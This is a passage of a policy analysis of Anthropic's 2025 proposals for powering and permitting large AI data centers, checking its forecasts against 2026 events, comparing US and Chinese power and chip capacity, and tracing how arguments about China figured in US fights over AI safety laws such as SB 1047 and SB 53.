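The change in the type of site matters because several smaller sites are easier to power than one enormous one. In a report that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes, researchers outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but they thought developers would probably build sites of several gigawatts first. Developers are therefore likely to prefer a single giant data center, but they could spread training across several sites if they can't get one.

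Other forecasters expected smaller training runs in 2028. RAND, whose world total Anthropic used, estimated that training could demand up to 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. In August 2025, EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, published *Scaling Intelligence* with Epoch AI. As S&P Global reported, the largest training runs then used 100 to 150 megawatts, and the researchers expected that to grow two- to threefold a year, reaching 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. To get from 150 megawatts to Anthropic's figure of 5 GW in three years, power use would have to more than triple every year. Anthropic expected training runs to reach that scale one or two years sooner than the other forecasters did.

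### Ten times as much new power

Anthropic wrote that China had added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added about a tenth as much. The technology writer Azeem Azhar had already made the same comparison with 2023 figures, 355 GW for China and 29 GW for the United States. Both sets of figures are accurate measures of new generating capacity, but they are less relevant to AI than they seem.

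These gigawatts are nameplate capacity, the most that a plant can produce under good conditions. A solar farm produces nothing at night and a wind farm produces little on a calm day, while a data center training a model runs around the clock for weeks or months. The Delaware Valley Journal gives a breakdown from Caroline Wang, the analyst whose work Anthropic cited: of the 429 GW China connected in 2024, 83 percent was wind and solar, and 54 GW was coal and gas.

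As a rough estimate, if wind and solar plants average a sixth of their rated output over the year and everything else averages half, China's 429 GW of new capacity would deliver about 96 GW on average. The same correction applies to the United States, where most of the new capacity in 2024 was also solar. The correction therefore cuts the 400 GW by about three-quarters but leaves the ratio between the two countries much the same.

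China also added more steady generating capacity than the United States. Its new coal and gas plants alone, at 54 GW, exceeded all the capacity the United States added that year apart from storage. Solar power can be useful to AI companies too. Anthropic thought that solar power, batteries and geothermal plants might be the cheapest choices for training sites over the next few years, before new kinds of nuclear reactor were ready.

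A larger problem is that the figures cover whole economies. Nearly all of China's new plants serve factories, homes, railways and everything else on its grid. The American total was low partly because demand for power had grown by less than 1 percent a year for two decades, as Anthropic noted. Yet in the report's summary Anthropic put the 400 GW in the same sentence as the claim that China was "rapidly building AI infrastructure", so a reader could easily take the figure as a measure of data center capacity. The report's evidence on China's data centers was much weaker, chiefly a program of computing hubs in the country's western regions. According to the news article it cited, Chinese spending on the hubs was $6.1 billion over two years, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for Stargate, their American data center project.

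China's speed is better evidence for Anthropic's argument than its total. According to Anthropic's report, construction permits there typically take three to six months, while some federal and local approvals in the United States take years. Anthropic also noted that American companies built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, down from an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014. Low demand might explain part of that fall but probably not all of it. Anthropic wanted faster use of existing federal powers. It said the United States should not copy China's methods, since officials there often skirt environmental reviews or fail to enforce them.

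### Why China has power and lacks compute

A data center needs both electricity and chips, and the scarcer of the two sets the limit. Patel and colleagues made this point in the article from which Anthropic took its SemiAnalysis forecast. They called China the best country at building new power generation and thought it would probably lead in gigawatt-scale data centers if it could get the chips. Because it couldn't, they wrote, "the US is dominating here". Anthropic's July comparison included China's power but omitted its chip shortage, although that shortage had been the main subject of Amodei's writing in January.

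Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, has a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. Researchers use the H100 chip as a unit, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they convert other chips to it by dividing each chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has just 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

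Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's IT power at 946 megawatts in September 2026. Horinger has about 18 percent of Colossus 2's power and about 7 percent of its compute, so it needs around two and a half times as much electricity for the same work.

China has enough cheap electricity to make up for that penalty. Matching Colossus 2 with equipment like Horinger's would take about 2.4 GW of IT power, less than a twentieth of the coal and gas capacity that China added in 2024. SemiAnalysis describes Huawei doing something similar on a smaller scale with its CloudMatrix system, which links 384 chips. Each chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but CloudMatrix has five times as many chips as the comparable Nvidia system and almost twice the total computing power.

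It also uses up chips faster, and China is short of them. Matching Colossus 2 would take the equivalent of fourteen Horingers, or about $91 billion if each cost the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first. The main obstacle to making the chips is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia also gets more computing out of each gigabyte, nearly three times as much in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia a lead in total computing output of roughly 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028.

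The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. It calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. Chinese chips are also held back by their software. Epoch AI finds their programming tools buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

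China's power lead would matter a great deal if it could import advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 is newer than the H100 but draws about as much power, so three million would need around 5 GW. An American company might wait years for a grid connection of that size, while China adds many times that much generating capacity each year.

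Read this way, the comparison supports export controls better than it supports faster American permits. As long as chips are China's limit, faster permits would enlarge the American lead in compute, but they would not counter any imminent Chinese use of spare electricity. Anthropic could reply that chip shortages can end faster than grids can grow. Azhar wrote that capable Chinese chips were only a matter of time and that China could then power huge training clusters. New American transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average, so a government that waited for the chip gap to close would start too late. This is a sound reason to build lines and power plants early, but it gives less support to the 2028 deadline, because Epoch AI expects the gap in chip output to still be enormous by then.

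### The forecasts and the 2026 record

By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check Anthropic's forecasts against events, though the target dates were still one or two years away. No one publishes measurements of how much power American AI uses, but Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI power capacity was about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It bases this estimate on chip sales, multiplying the chips' power by 2.5 to allow for networking, cooling and other equipment. The estimate would include chips that had been sold but were waiting for a data center to be finished, so actual use was probably lower.

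If the United States had half to three-quarters of that capacity, it had 15 to 22 GW. The August 2025 EPRI study, which Epoch AI also worked on, estimated American AI capacity at only about 5 GW and projected that it would not pass 50 GW until 2030. The difference must partly reflect what the researchers counted. The uncertainty about current capacity is therefore as large as many of the disagreements about future capacity.

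Estimates of new construction vary almost as widely. SemiAnalysis expected American data centers of all kinds to add 21 GW in 2026 and called headlines about delays overblown. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, counted 12 GW of planned capacity for the year and reported delays or cancellations for nearly half of it. Adding the lower construction figure to the lower starting point, and the higher to the higher, gives a range of 21 to 43 GW by the end of 2026, if one generously assumes that all of the new capacity is for AI. From the bottom of that range, AI capacity would have to grow by a little over 50 percent a year to reach 50 GW by the end of 2028, which is slower than RAND's forecast assumed. The July estimate looks attainable and could prove too low. The March target of 50 additional gigawatts by 2027 looks attainable only if the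 higher estimates are right.

The forecasts for single sites can be tested more precisely. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 GW with cooling included, so one site passed the 1 GW that RAND forecast for 2028 about two years early. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued from September 2026, the largest site would have about 2.7 GW at the end of 2027 and would pass 5 GW around September 2028. Anthropic's March forecast of 5 GW by 2027 would then be wrong, while its July forecast of 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028 would be close.

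That is better than the more cautious forecasts of 2025 implied, but it depends on two more years of doubling. A site's size is also only an upper limit on the training run inside it, since the owner may use part of the site to serve customers. Some of the best-known projects are also spreading their capacity across several sites. Epoch AI expects Stargate to exceed 9 GW by 2029 across seven American sites, an average of 1.3 GW each. Only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026.

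It is harder to say whether electricity has held American developers back, because companies find ways around a shortage. Council on Foreign Relations analysts point to a Duke University study that found existing American grids could take roughly 100 GW of new demand without new power plants or lines, if the new users cut their consumption for short periods when the grid was under strain. Anthropic's July report listed the same idea as an option for utilities, which could connect large customers sooner if they agreed to use less on peak days. If enough data centers accepted such terms, the existing grid could supply twice the 50 GW in Anthropic's national estimate. However, companies that train models on very expensive chips may not want to switch them off, and spare capacity spread across the country doesn't easily add up to 5 GW in one place.

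Developers have also stopped waiting for the grid. SemiAnalysis agrees with Anthropic that grid capacity is growing too slowly, but it expects power plants at the data centers themselves to supply well over half of new American sites from 2028. It also says that shortages of gas turbines proved far easier to overcome than many had feared. Anthropic had thought that supplying a 5 GW site entirely from its own plants by 2028 would be difficult, and had argued for faster grid connections partly for that reason. A company that generates its own electricity pays more, and its neighbors may get more pollution, but it doesn't necessarily face years of delay. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

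The worst delays in 2026 involved equipment. Lead times for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for data centers to use, were 24 to 30 months before the AI buildout but had stretched to four or five years, according to NYU DRI. China is the largest producer of this equipment. An Ohio utility had paused all new data center connections because its grid could not absorb the load. Anthropic had warned about transformers in July 2025, when it put lead times for American producers at about three years and suggested loan guarantees and strategic reserves. But most of its report concerned permits, land and grid approvals, and faster approval does little to speed up a project that is waiting for a transformer.

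## July 2025: the federal powers Anthropic proposed to use, and what was adopted

In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic argued that the president could remove obstacles to building very large data centers without new legislation. It proposed using powers that federal agencies already held over land, environmental reviews, power lines and, in an emergency, the grid. Most of its proposals would move decisions from counties, states or utilities to federal agencies, or speed up federal decisions. Two days after the report came out, the White House adopted many of the same ideas about land and environmental review. President Trump also revoked a Biden order that required agencies to make developers on federal land cooperate with government evaluations of their AI models.

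### Federal land instead of local zoning

A company that builds on private land usually needs land-use permits from the local government, and sometimes from the state. Anthropic described zoning as one of the most common reasons energy projects fail. It cited a survey of wind and solar developers, and the finding may not apply to data centers, which take up far less land than wind and solar projects.

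Anthropic proposed that the Defense and Energy Departments lease some of their land for data centers. It favored sites in the West, near land managed by the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which could hold solar farms and geothermal plants to power the data centers. Projects on the leased sites don't need state or local land-use permits, and a federal agency would instead review them under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Anthropic called this exchange "highly advantageous for builders", because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little control over a county's.

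Residents would lose real power in the exchange. A county board can reject a project because its voters don't want it. NEPA requires an agency to study the harm a project might do, but the agency can still approve it. Anthropic asked officials to pick sites where construction would do little harm to nearby communities. Its proposal gave those communities no formal role in the choice, which the government would make "in partnership with industry".

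### Shorter environmental reviews

Under NEPA, an agency writes a full environmental impact statement for a project likely to have significant effects, and this can take years. A shorter assessment is enough when the agency finds no significant impact. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that normally do little harm, so each new project in that class needs no detailed study of its own.

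Anthropic wanted agencies to use the shorter forms of review where they could and to start work early. In a "programmatic" review, an agency would study the general effects of AI data centers before anyone had chosen a site, and later count that work toward the review of each project. Agencies could also reuse old studies, such as the Navy's 2024 assessment of a data center at an air station in Lemoore, California, or BLM's study of solar power on more than 30 million acres. They could also borrow one another's exclusions. Anthropic highlighted an Air Force exclusion for projects similar to ones that earlier reviews had found harmless, which BLM might use to approve geothermal plants.

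These steps leave the public with less to respond to. People have little reason to comment on a general study of data centers when they don't know that anyone plans to build one near them. By the time an agency names the site, it may have settled many of the questions they would have asked. Supporters can answer that data centers share many effects, and that repeating the same study for each one takes staff away from unusual cases.

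Anthropic used national security as the legal basis for another of its NEPA proposals. Agencies already had an exception for emergencies, and Anthropic wanted new rules with a broader exemption that would allow faster reviews for projects "with deep national security significance", such as large AI training sites. It also suggested asking Congress for a narrow NEPA exemption for AI data centers on federal land. Anthropic did not limit either exemption to data centers that do military or government work, so a site that trained models for commercial sale could qualify.

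Anthropic was more cautious about other environmental laws. It expected ordinary procedures to be enough for most air-quality and endangered-species approvals, though it pointed out possible exemptions in both laws. It found no exemption that clearly applied to wetlands or historic sites, and recommended choosing land that avoided them. It also suggested that the Environmental Protection Agency explore letting states write security exemptions into the permits that large new sources of air pollution need before construction. For people living near gas turbines, as some Memphis residents do, such an exemption could matter more than any change to NEPA, because an air permit can limit what a plant emits.

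### Power lines without state approval

State utility commissions normally decide whether a company may build a new power line and where it will run. Landowners along the route and consumer advocates can argue their case before the commissions. Anthropic blamed these proceedings for much of the delay in building lines and proposed ways to avoid them. A line that crosses only federal land needs no state approval. For other routes, Anthropic proposed using Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which allows the Energy Department to join private developers in building or upgrading lines.

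The legal reasoning is that a state cannot regulate a federal agency unless Congress has waived the agency's immunity. The Energy Department concluded in 2016 that the 2005 act contains no such waiver. On that reading, the department can approve a transmission line it takes part in without the state's consent. Section 1222 applies only where two federal power agencies operate, mostly in the West. However, Anthropic noted that the 2021 infrastructure act gave the department similar powers and a $2.5 billion credit line.

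Anthropic proposed to use these powers for short transmission lines, several dozen miles long and within a single state, and to charge developers instead of ratepayers for them. Households might pay less this way than if a state commission spread the cost over everyone's bills. But they would have to trust the Energy Department, which would both approve the line and be the developer's partner.

### Faster grid connections and the last-resort powers

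Anthropic wanted utilities to connect new power plants to the grid in two to three years instead of four to six. Most of its ideas left the decision with utilities, which could study applications in batches, auction places in the queue, or give earlier reviews to projects "critical for national security". Other applicants in the queue, who may be trying to connect a factory or a wind farm, have the most to lose from such priority.

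If cooperation failed, Anthropic thought the government might be able to order a connection. The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritize some orders for goods and services to support the national defense. Anthropic reasoned that a grid connection is a service, and that leadership in AI is vital to preserving "democratic countries' military advantages". The president could therefore be justified in making utilities connect a training site, but only if the site needed the connection and could not get it any other way.

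The first condition could rule out the many sites whose developers plan to generate their own power. But Anthropic did not propose that anyone outside the executive branch check whether a site met the conditions, so the president who wanted to give the order would presumably also decide whether the site qualified.

The other power is Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order temporary connections in an emergency, including one caused by a sudden increase in demand for electricity. Anthropic suggested that the secretary explore whether the growth of AI met that definition. The growth of AI is an awkward fit for a "sudden" increase, since Anthropic was forecasting the demand three years ahead. The secretary would also have to renew each order every 90 days. Covering a two-year wait for a permanent connection would take eight or nine consecutive orders, a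 poor basis for investing tens of billions of dollars.

Anthropic described both powers as last resorts. It acknowledged that some of its options had political or economic drawbacks, and said it was listing the options to inform officials' decisions. It also rejected Chinese-style permitting as contrary to American values and wrote that the buildout should keep prices low for ratepayers. These caveats make the report more careful than a simple demand for deregulation, but they also make it hard to tell which options Anthropic wanted the government to use.

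### One site, from lease to operation

In an appendix, Anthropic gave target dates for each part of a project on federal land and warned that they were not forecasts. A company might, for example, want to build a 5 GW training site on a military range in the Southwest.

Between July and December 2025, the Defense Department would pick the site, invite proposals and choose the company. Over the same months, BLM would lease nearby land for solar, gas and geothermal plants, and the Energy Department would find a partner to build the power line. By June 2026, agencies would finish the general study of data centers and any extra review the site needed. They would also approve the solar farms, the route of the line and the division of its costs. Permits for the gas plants would follow late in 2026.

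Construction of the data center would begin around mid-2026 and take 18 to 24 months. Anthropic aimed to finish it in early 2028, about when the solar farms, batteries and power line would also be ready. The gas and geothermal plants would not be ready until late 2028, so the site would probably open on partial power. Solar panels could not easily fill the gap, because if they averaged a quarter of their rated output, running a 5 GW site around the clock would take 20 GW of panels. That is about half the generating capacity the United States added in 2024. A grid connection that took two to three years from early 2026 would be ready between early 2028 and early 2029.

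This schedule has almost no slack, and Anthropic assumed that suppliers and lenders would cause no significant delay. Its dates for gas plants do not include the wait for turbines. Transformer delays alone could make the plan fail. In 2026, NYU DRI found lead times of four years or more for transformers. With lead times that long, a company that ordered one when it signed its lease in December 2025 would receive it at the end of 2029 at the earliest.

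### The testing condition in Biden's order

President Biden had offered developers a similar arrangement in January 2025, but with many more conditions. His Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each. Companies would compete for leases, aim to start construction by January 1, 2026, and have the data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

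Biden also ordered a general environmental study of data centers, a search for categorical exclusions, the use of BLM land for power plants, and federal help with power lines. Anthropic's report covers much of the same ground, down to supply forecasts for transformers and government purchases of them. But Biden told the two departments to write a long list of obligations into the leases, as far as their legal authority and the national interest allowed. Among other things, developers would have to:

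- obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour;
- pay all the costs of the project, including power lines, environmental reviews and fair market rent for the land;
- follow federal security standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to facilitate research and evaluations of models developed or run at the site, to assess national-security and other significant risks;
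- plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups and small firms.

The agreement with the AI Safety Institute tied the use of federal land to safety scrutiny. *Build AI in America* did not make leases, faster reviews or grid connections depend on outside testing of a developer's models, or on protecting those models from theft. Its closest proposal was for cybersecurity requirements on imported energy equipment.

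| Terms for data centers on federal land | Biden's order, January 2025 | Anthropic's report, July 21, 2025 | Trump's order, July 23, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of AI models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None | None |
| Protection of model weights | Federal security standards | None | None |
| Source of power | New clean power | Developer's choice | No requirement |
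| Cost of new power lines | Developer pays | Developer pays for lines the Energy Department approves | No requirement |
| Local communities | Agencies seek their input | Agencies choose sites that limit harm to them | No requirement |

Biden's order made the evaluations a condition of a lease, which a company could avoid by building elsewhere. This weakens the defense that land and energy agencies lack authority over AI models. The order was still in force when Anthropic published its report, but Anthropic did not mention it or ask the government to keep or drop the condition.

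The omission probably had only a small effect on safety. Biden's order required developers to cooperate with evaluations, but their models did not have to pass them, and the institute could not block a release. Companies that built on private land would not have been subject to the condition. Self-interest does not explain the omission very well, because Anthropic already worked with the institute voluntarily. The condition would have required little extra of it and might have bound less willing competitors. Anthropic gave no explanation, but it may have judged that a Biden policy had no chance with the Trump White House.

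### What the White House adopted two days later

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy, has a chapter on infrastructure that overlaps heavily with Anthropic's proposals. The White House recommended new categorical exclusions for data centers, the use of federal land, and a possible nationwide permit for construction that affects wetlands. For the grid, it recommended getting more out of existing lines and finding ways for large customers to manage their power use when supply was tight. It also wanted to expand FAST-41, a program that coordinates and tracks federal permits for big projects.

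Trump turned much of this into instructions the same day. His order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), gave agencies ten days to list exclusions that could help data centers. It directed the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites and allowed the Defense Department to lease land on military bases. It also set a presumption that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would not by itself trigger a NEPA review.

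Data center projects could qualify for this help by protecting national security, among other ways. An AI data center also qualified if it needed more than 100 megawatts of new power, a fiftieth of what Anthropic expected a frontier training run to use in 2028, or if its sponsor committed at least $500 million. A large commercial data center could therefore benefit without showing any security purpose, even though Trump introduced the order by calling such technologies essential to national security and prosperity. Here the security argument did help present ordinary commercial growth as a national task. But the administration drafted the order, and Anthropic's most forceful proposals applied more narrowly, to frontier training sites.

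Neither Trump's order nor the plan's infrastructure chapter mentions Anthropic's boldest proposals, which were to use Section 1222 and to force grid connections under the Defense Production Act or Section 202(c). These omissions matter because the Defense Production Act proposal depended most on national security for its legal basis. Leases and categorical exclusions rest on ordinary land and environmental law, so agencies can use them for projects with no military value. Anthropic also wanted developers to choose freely among power sources, but the order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and omits solar and wind.

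In its response to the plan, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its March submission. It praised the plan's support for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, but said it would have liked more on requiring developers to publish their safety tests. The response does not mention the lease condition on evaluations that Trump had just revoked.

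### Agreement is weak evidence of influence

The July report probably came too late to shape the documents that the White House released two days later. The March submission could have influenced them, but the government was already moving in that direction. Biden had ordered the search for federal sites in January. CoStar News' *Trump administration offers federal lands for data center development* (2025) reported that in early April the Energy Department named 16 places where companies could build data centers and power plants. IFP had published its own proposals for AI infrastructure in October 2024, and Anthropic cited them. OpenAI, answering the same White House request as Anthropic, also asked for faster permits.

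Anthropic had access to the administration. Amodei joined Trump and several energy executives at a summit in Pittsburgh that July, where Anthropic announced $2 million in gifts to Carnegie Mellon University, half of it for energy research. Officials could hear the company's views, but this access does not show that they changed policy because of them. The White House did not take up the proposals that would be easiest to trace to Anthropic, such as ordering grid connections under the Defense Production Act. The July policy would probably have looked much the same without Anthropic, although the support of a company known for warning about AI's dangers may have made it easier to defend.

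### What agencies did in 2025 and 2026

The Energy Department moved quickly at first. On July 24, 2025, it narrowed its 16 sites to four, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. In September it opened the first competition, for land at Idaho National Laboratory (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). The deadlines for Idaho, Tennessee and South Carolina fell between early November and early December, according to Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power*. These dates were close to Anthropic's timeline, but only the Idaho site was in the West, where Anthropic had hoped to use BLM land for power.

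Choosing developers took much longer. Anthropic's target was for the government to choose them by December 2025 and finish the approvals by June 2026. The government did not choose a company for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina until July 2026, when it selected Amentum, an engineering contractor, and that choice only opened negotiations over a lease. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reported that Amentum planned to build a data center there with 2 GW of its own power.

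The most detailed plan is for Paducah, Kentucky, where the investment company Brookfield will develop a 1.8 GW data center campus and NextEra Energy will build 2 GW of gas-fired power and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that using federal land this way would "ensure the United States wins the AI race". The department expects construction to finish in 2031, three years after the date Anthropic had used to justify moving quickly. Although the site is on federal land, Kentucky's utility commission still has to approve the agreement to supply the power.

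Anthropic had suggested using Bureau of Land Management (BLM) land mainly for power plants and putting the data centers on Defense or Energy Department sites. BLM went further in June 2026, when it approved a data center on 88.5 acres of its own land near an existing solar plant outside Las Vegas. Its *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* cites Trump's permitting order. The 167-megawatt project meets the order's size threshold but has about a thirtieth of the capacity of the 5-gigawatt training site in Anthropic's forecast.

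Grid connections changed more slowly, and mainly through an independent regulator. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, found that major grid operators' rules for connecting large customers appeared inadequate for data centers. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) quoted a commissioner who said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act. The Department of Energy (2026) praised the decision, but *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that it did less than the administration wanted.

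In October, FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, to cut power to large customers that had not arranged for matching new generation. It did so partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

By November, grid operators had filed new proposals. PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators proposed rules for customers that could reduce their use or bring their own power supply. Anthropic had listed batch studies and flexible use among its options for utilities, so these filings come close to what it wanted. They are still proposals, and PJM's one-year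 period does not include the time needed to build any equipment required as a result of the review.

### Objections from neighbors, conservationists and consumers

The Nevada approval gave critics an example of how the public can lose its say when a project moves to federal land. Cowboy State Daily's *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that the proposal had no public comment period or town hall meeting. The site is within the city limits of Boulder City, which has fewer than 15,000 people. In *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026), the conservation group Center for Western Priorities accused Interior Secretary Doug Burgum of cutting the public out of decisions about public land.

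Supporters can reply that a long review might have found little environmental harm, because the site is small and close to an existing solar plant. They may be right, but that does not answer the complaint about who gets to decide. An agency can't be sure that residents have nothing useful to tell it if it never asks them. Biden's order set earlier deadlines than Anthropic's and still directed agencies to seek the views of local governments and communities, which suggests that agencies could move quickly without leaving residents out. However, Trump revoked the order before any data center project had shown whether agencies could do both.

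Conservationists also worry about precedent. Olivia Tanager of the Sierra Club's Toiyabe Chapter warned that the project would become "the blueprint for data centers across public lands in the West" (quoted in Our Public Lands and Waters, *Bureau of Land Management Approves First-Ever AI Data Center on Public Lands*, 2026). The climate news site Heatmap reported that at least two more projects, both with their own gas-fired power, were close to entering the federal permitting process. Gas plants would raise questions about air pollution that a data center beside a solar farm may not. In Wyoming, however, BLM had no applications for data centers on its land in August, although companies were proposing huge projects elsewhere in the state.

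Consumers worry that they will end up paying for power plants and power lines built for AI companies. Biden's leases would have made developers cover those costs on federal land. The Trump administration now relies on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Heatmap describes as a voluntary set of industry practices. The Energy Department presents Paducah as proof that this approach works, because the project's power plants and batteries would meet the campus's needs and send surplus power to the regional grid.

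The surplus could be small. Batteries don't generate electricity, and 2 GW of gas plants would exceed the demand of a 1.8 GW campus at full power by only about 10 percent. If a large turbine shut down for repairs, the campus might have to draw on the public grid. The terms of the power agreement would determine whether local households paid for that backup. In Kentucky, the state commission can examine those terms before approving them, a protection residents would not get from a voluntary pledge.

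## 2024–2026: the China argument in fights over AI safety law

Opponents of AI safety laws repeatedly warned about China between 2024 and 2026, with mixed results. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the first major state AI safety bill, and President Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety. But the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and California enacted a milder law, SB 53. Anthropic mostly supported regulation, though hesitantly at first, and continued to give its own warnings about China.

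### California's SB 1047

According to Transformer, SB 1047 was the first American proposal to require AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. It applied to models above set thresholds of compute and cost. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the opposition. In an early account of the bill published by the firm, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) explained that developers would have to certify a model's safety before they began training it, and would be legally liable for what other people did with it.

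a16z also paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." China was one complaint among several. Fortune (2024) reported that critics found the bill vague, feared liability for models that customers had modified, and expected harm to startups and to developers who release their models openly. As Lovely recounts in *Lies and deception*, an article hostile to the firm, a16z hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to speak against the bill. Astral Codex Ten names Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, as another prominent opponent.

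Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he did not mention China. His stated reasons may not have been his real ones, but the bill had enough powerful opponents to fail without the China argument.

Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047 in a dispute over enforcement. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalize developers before any harm had occurred. After they accepted many of its changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Amodei later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company was cautious in those years because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork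 and missed the real risks.

a16z did not need Anthropic's help to make the China argument. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in a 2023 essay against safety regulation. Newsom's veto also came before Amodei published his entente strategy.

### The revoked order and the ten-year moratorium

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The 2023 order, which was separate from Biden's later order on data center sites, had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said DeepSeek's new model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." This is the clearest case of an official citing China to defend removing a safety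 rule. But it is weak evidence that Trump revoked the order because of China, since the Republican platform had promised to repeal it six months before DeepSeek released the model.

The next target was state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. That spring Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, announced a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Also in 2025, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television ads about the AI race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would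 give China a chance "to surge ahead."

Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium in June. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, even though the White House and much of the industry backed the China argument. Anthropic probably played only a small part in that result. Republican governors wanted to keep their own laws, and some senators wanted to protect state rules on children's safety and on copying performers' voices.

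Three weeks later, in its response to the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic praised faster permits for data centers and repeated that a ten-year moratorium was "too blunt an instrument." Anthropic preferred a single national standard and shared the administration's concern about a "burdensome patchwork" of laws, but it opposed blocking the states if the federal government failed to act.

### SB 53 and the return of preemption

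California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a model to pass a test before release. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and Amodei credits the company with helping to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act in New York, and SB 315 in Illinois.

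SB 53 is a good deal weaker than the original SB 1047, and the history only partly supports attributing the difference to the race framing. After his veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, who recommended disclosure as a starting point. Anthropic also favored disclosure at the time, hoping it would produce the evidence for stricter laws. By 2026 Amodei thought such laws were overdue. He called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

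Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were again seeking preemption, meaning federal action to block state AI laws, and were circulating new language. After that attempt stalled, Trump signed an executive order in December. The order could not cancel state laws by itself, but it told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Part of its official justification was that AI is a race with adversaries and that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it.

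By June 2026 the main proposal in the House was more modest. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would preempt state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

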